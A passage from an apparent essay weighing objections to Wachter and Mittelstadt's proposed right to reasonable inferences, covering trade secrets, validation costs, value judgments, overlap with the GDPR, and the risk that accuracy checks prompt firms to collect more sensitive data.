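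Companies object that they would have to reveal trade secrets. This objection is only partly convincing, because they could show a regulator how accurate a system is without publishing how it works. Cost is a more serious objection. Large companies draw millions of inferences, and a small developer may not be able to afford a validation study for each kind. Limiting the right to high-risk inferences would reduce the burden, but companies and regulators would then argue about which inferences are high-risk.

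It is also unclear who decides what is reasonable. Statisticians can check accuracy, but whether an employer may infer conscientiousness from an essay is a question of values, which regulators in different countries may answer differently. Critics can also argue that the proposed right adds little, since the GDPR already requires fairness, accuracy and an assessment of risky profiling in advance. The CJEU's rulings since 2019 also protect inferences much better than Wachter and Mittelstadt feared. Their proposal would still add a duty to justify the conclusion itself before using it, instead of leaving each user to discover and dispute it.

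The accuracy requirement could backfire. To prove that its scores were valid, the company might ask thousands of users to fill in attachment questionnaires, which would give it more sensitive data and a better tool for exploiting them. The right therefore protects people like Anna only if regulators examine the purpose of the profiling as seriously as its accuracy, since a company could eventually make its profiles accurate enough to meet the requirement.
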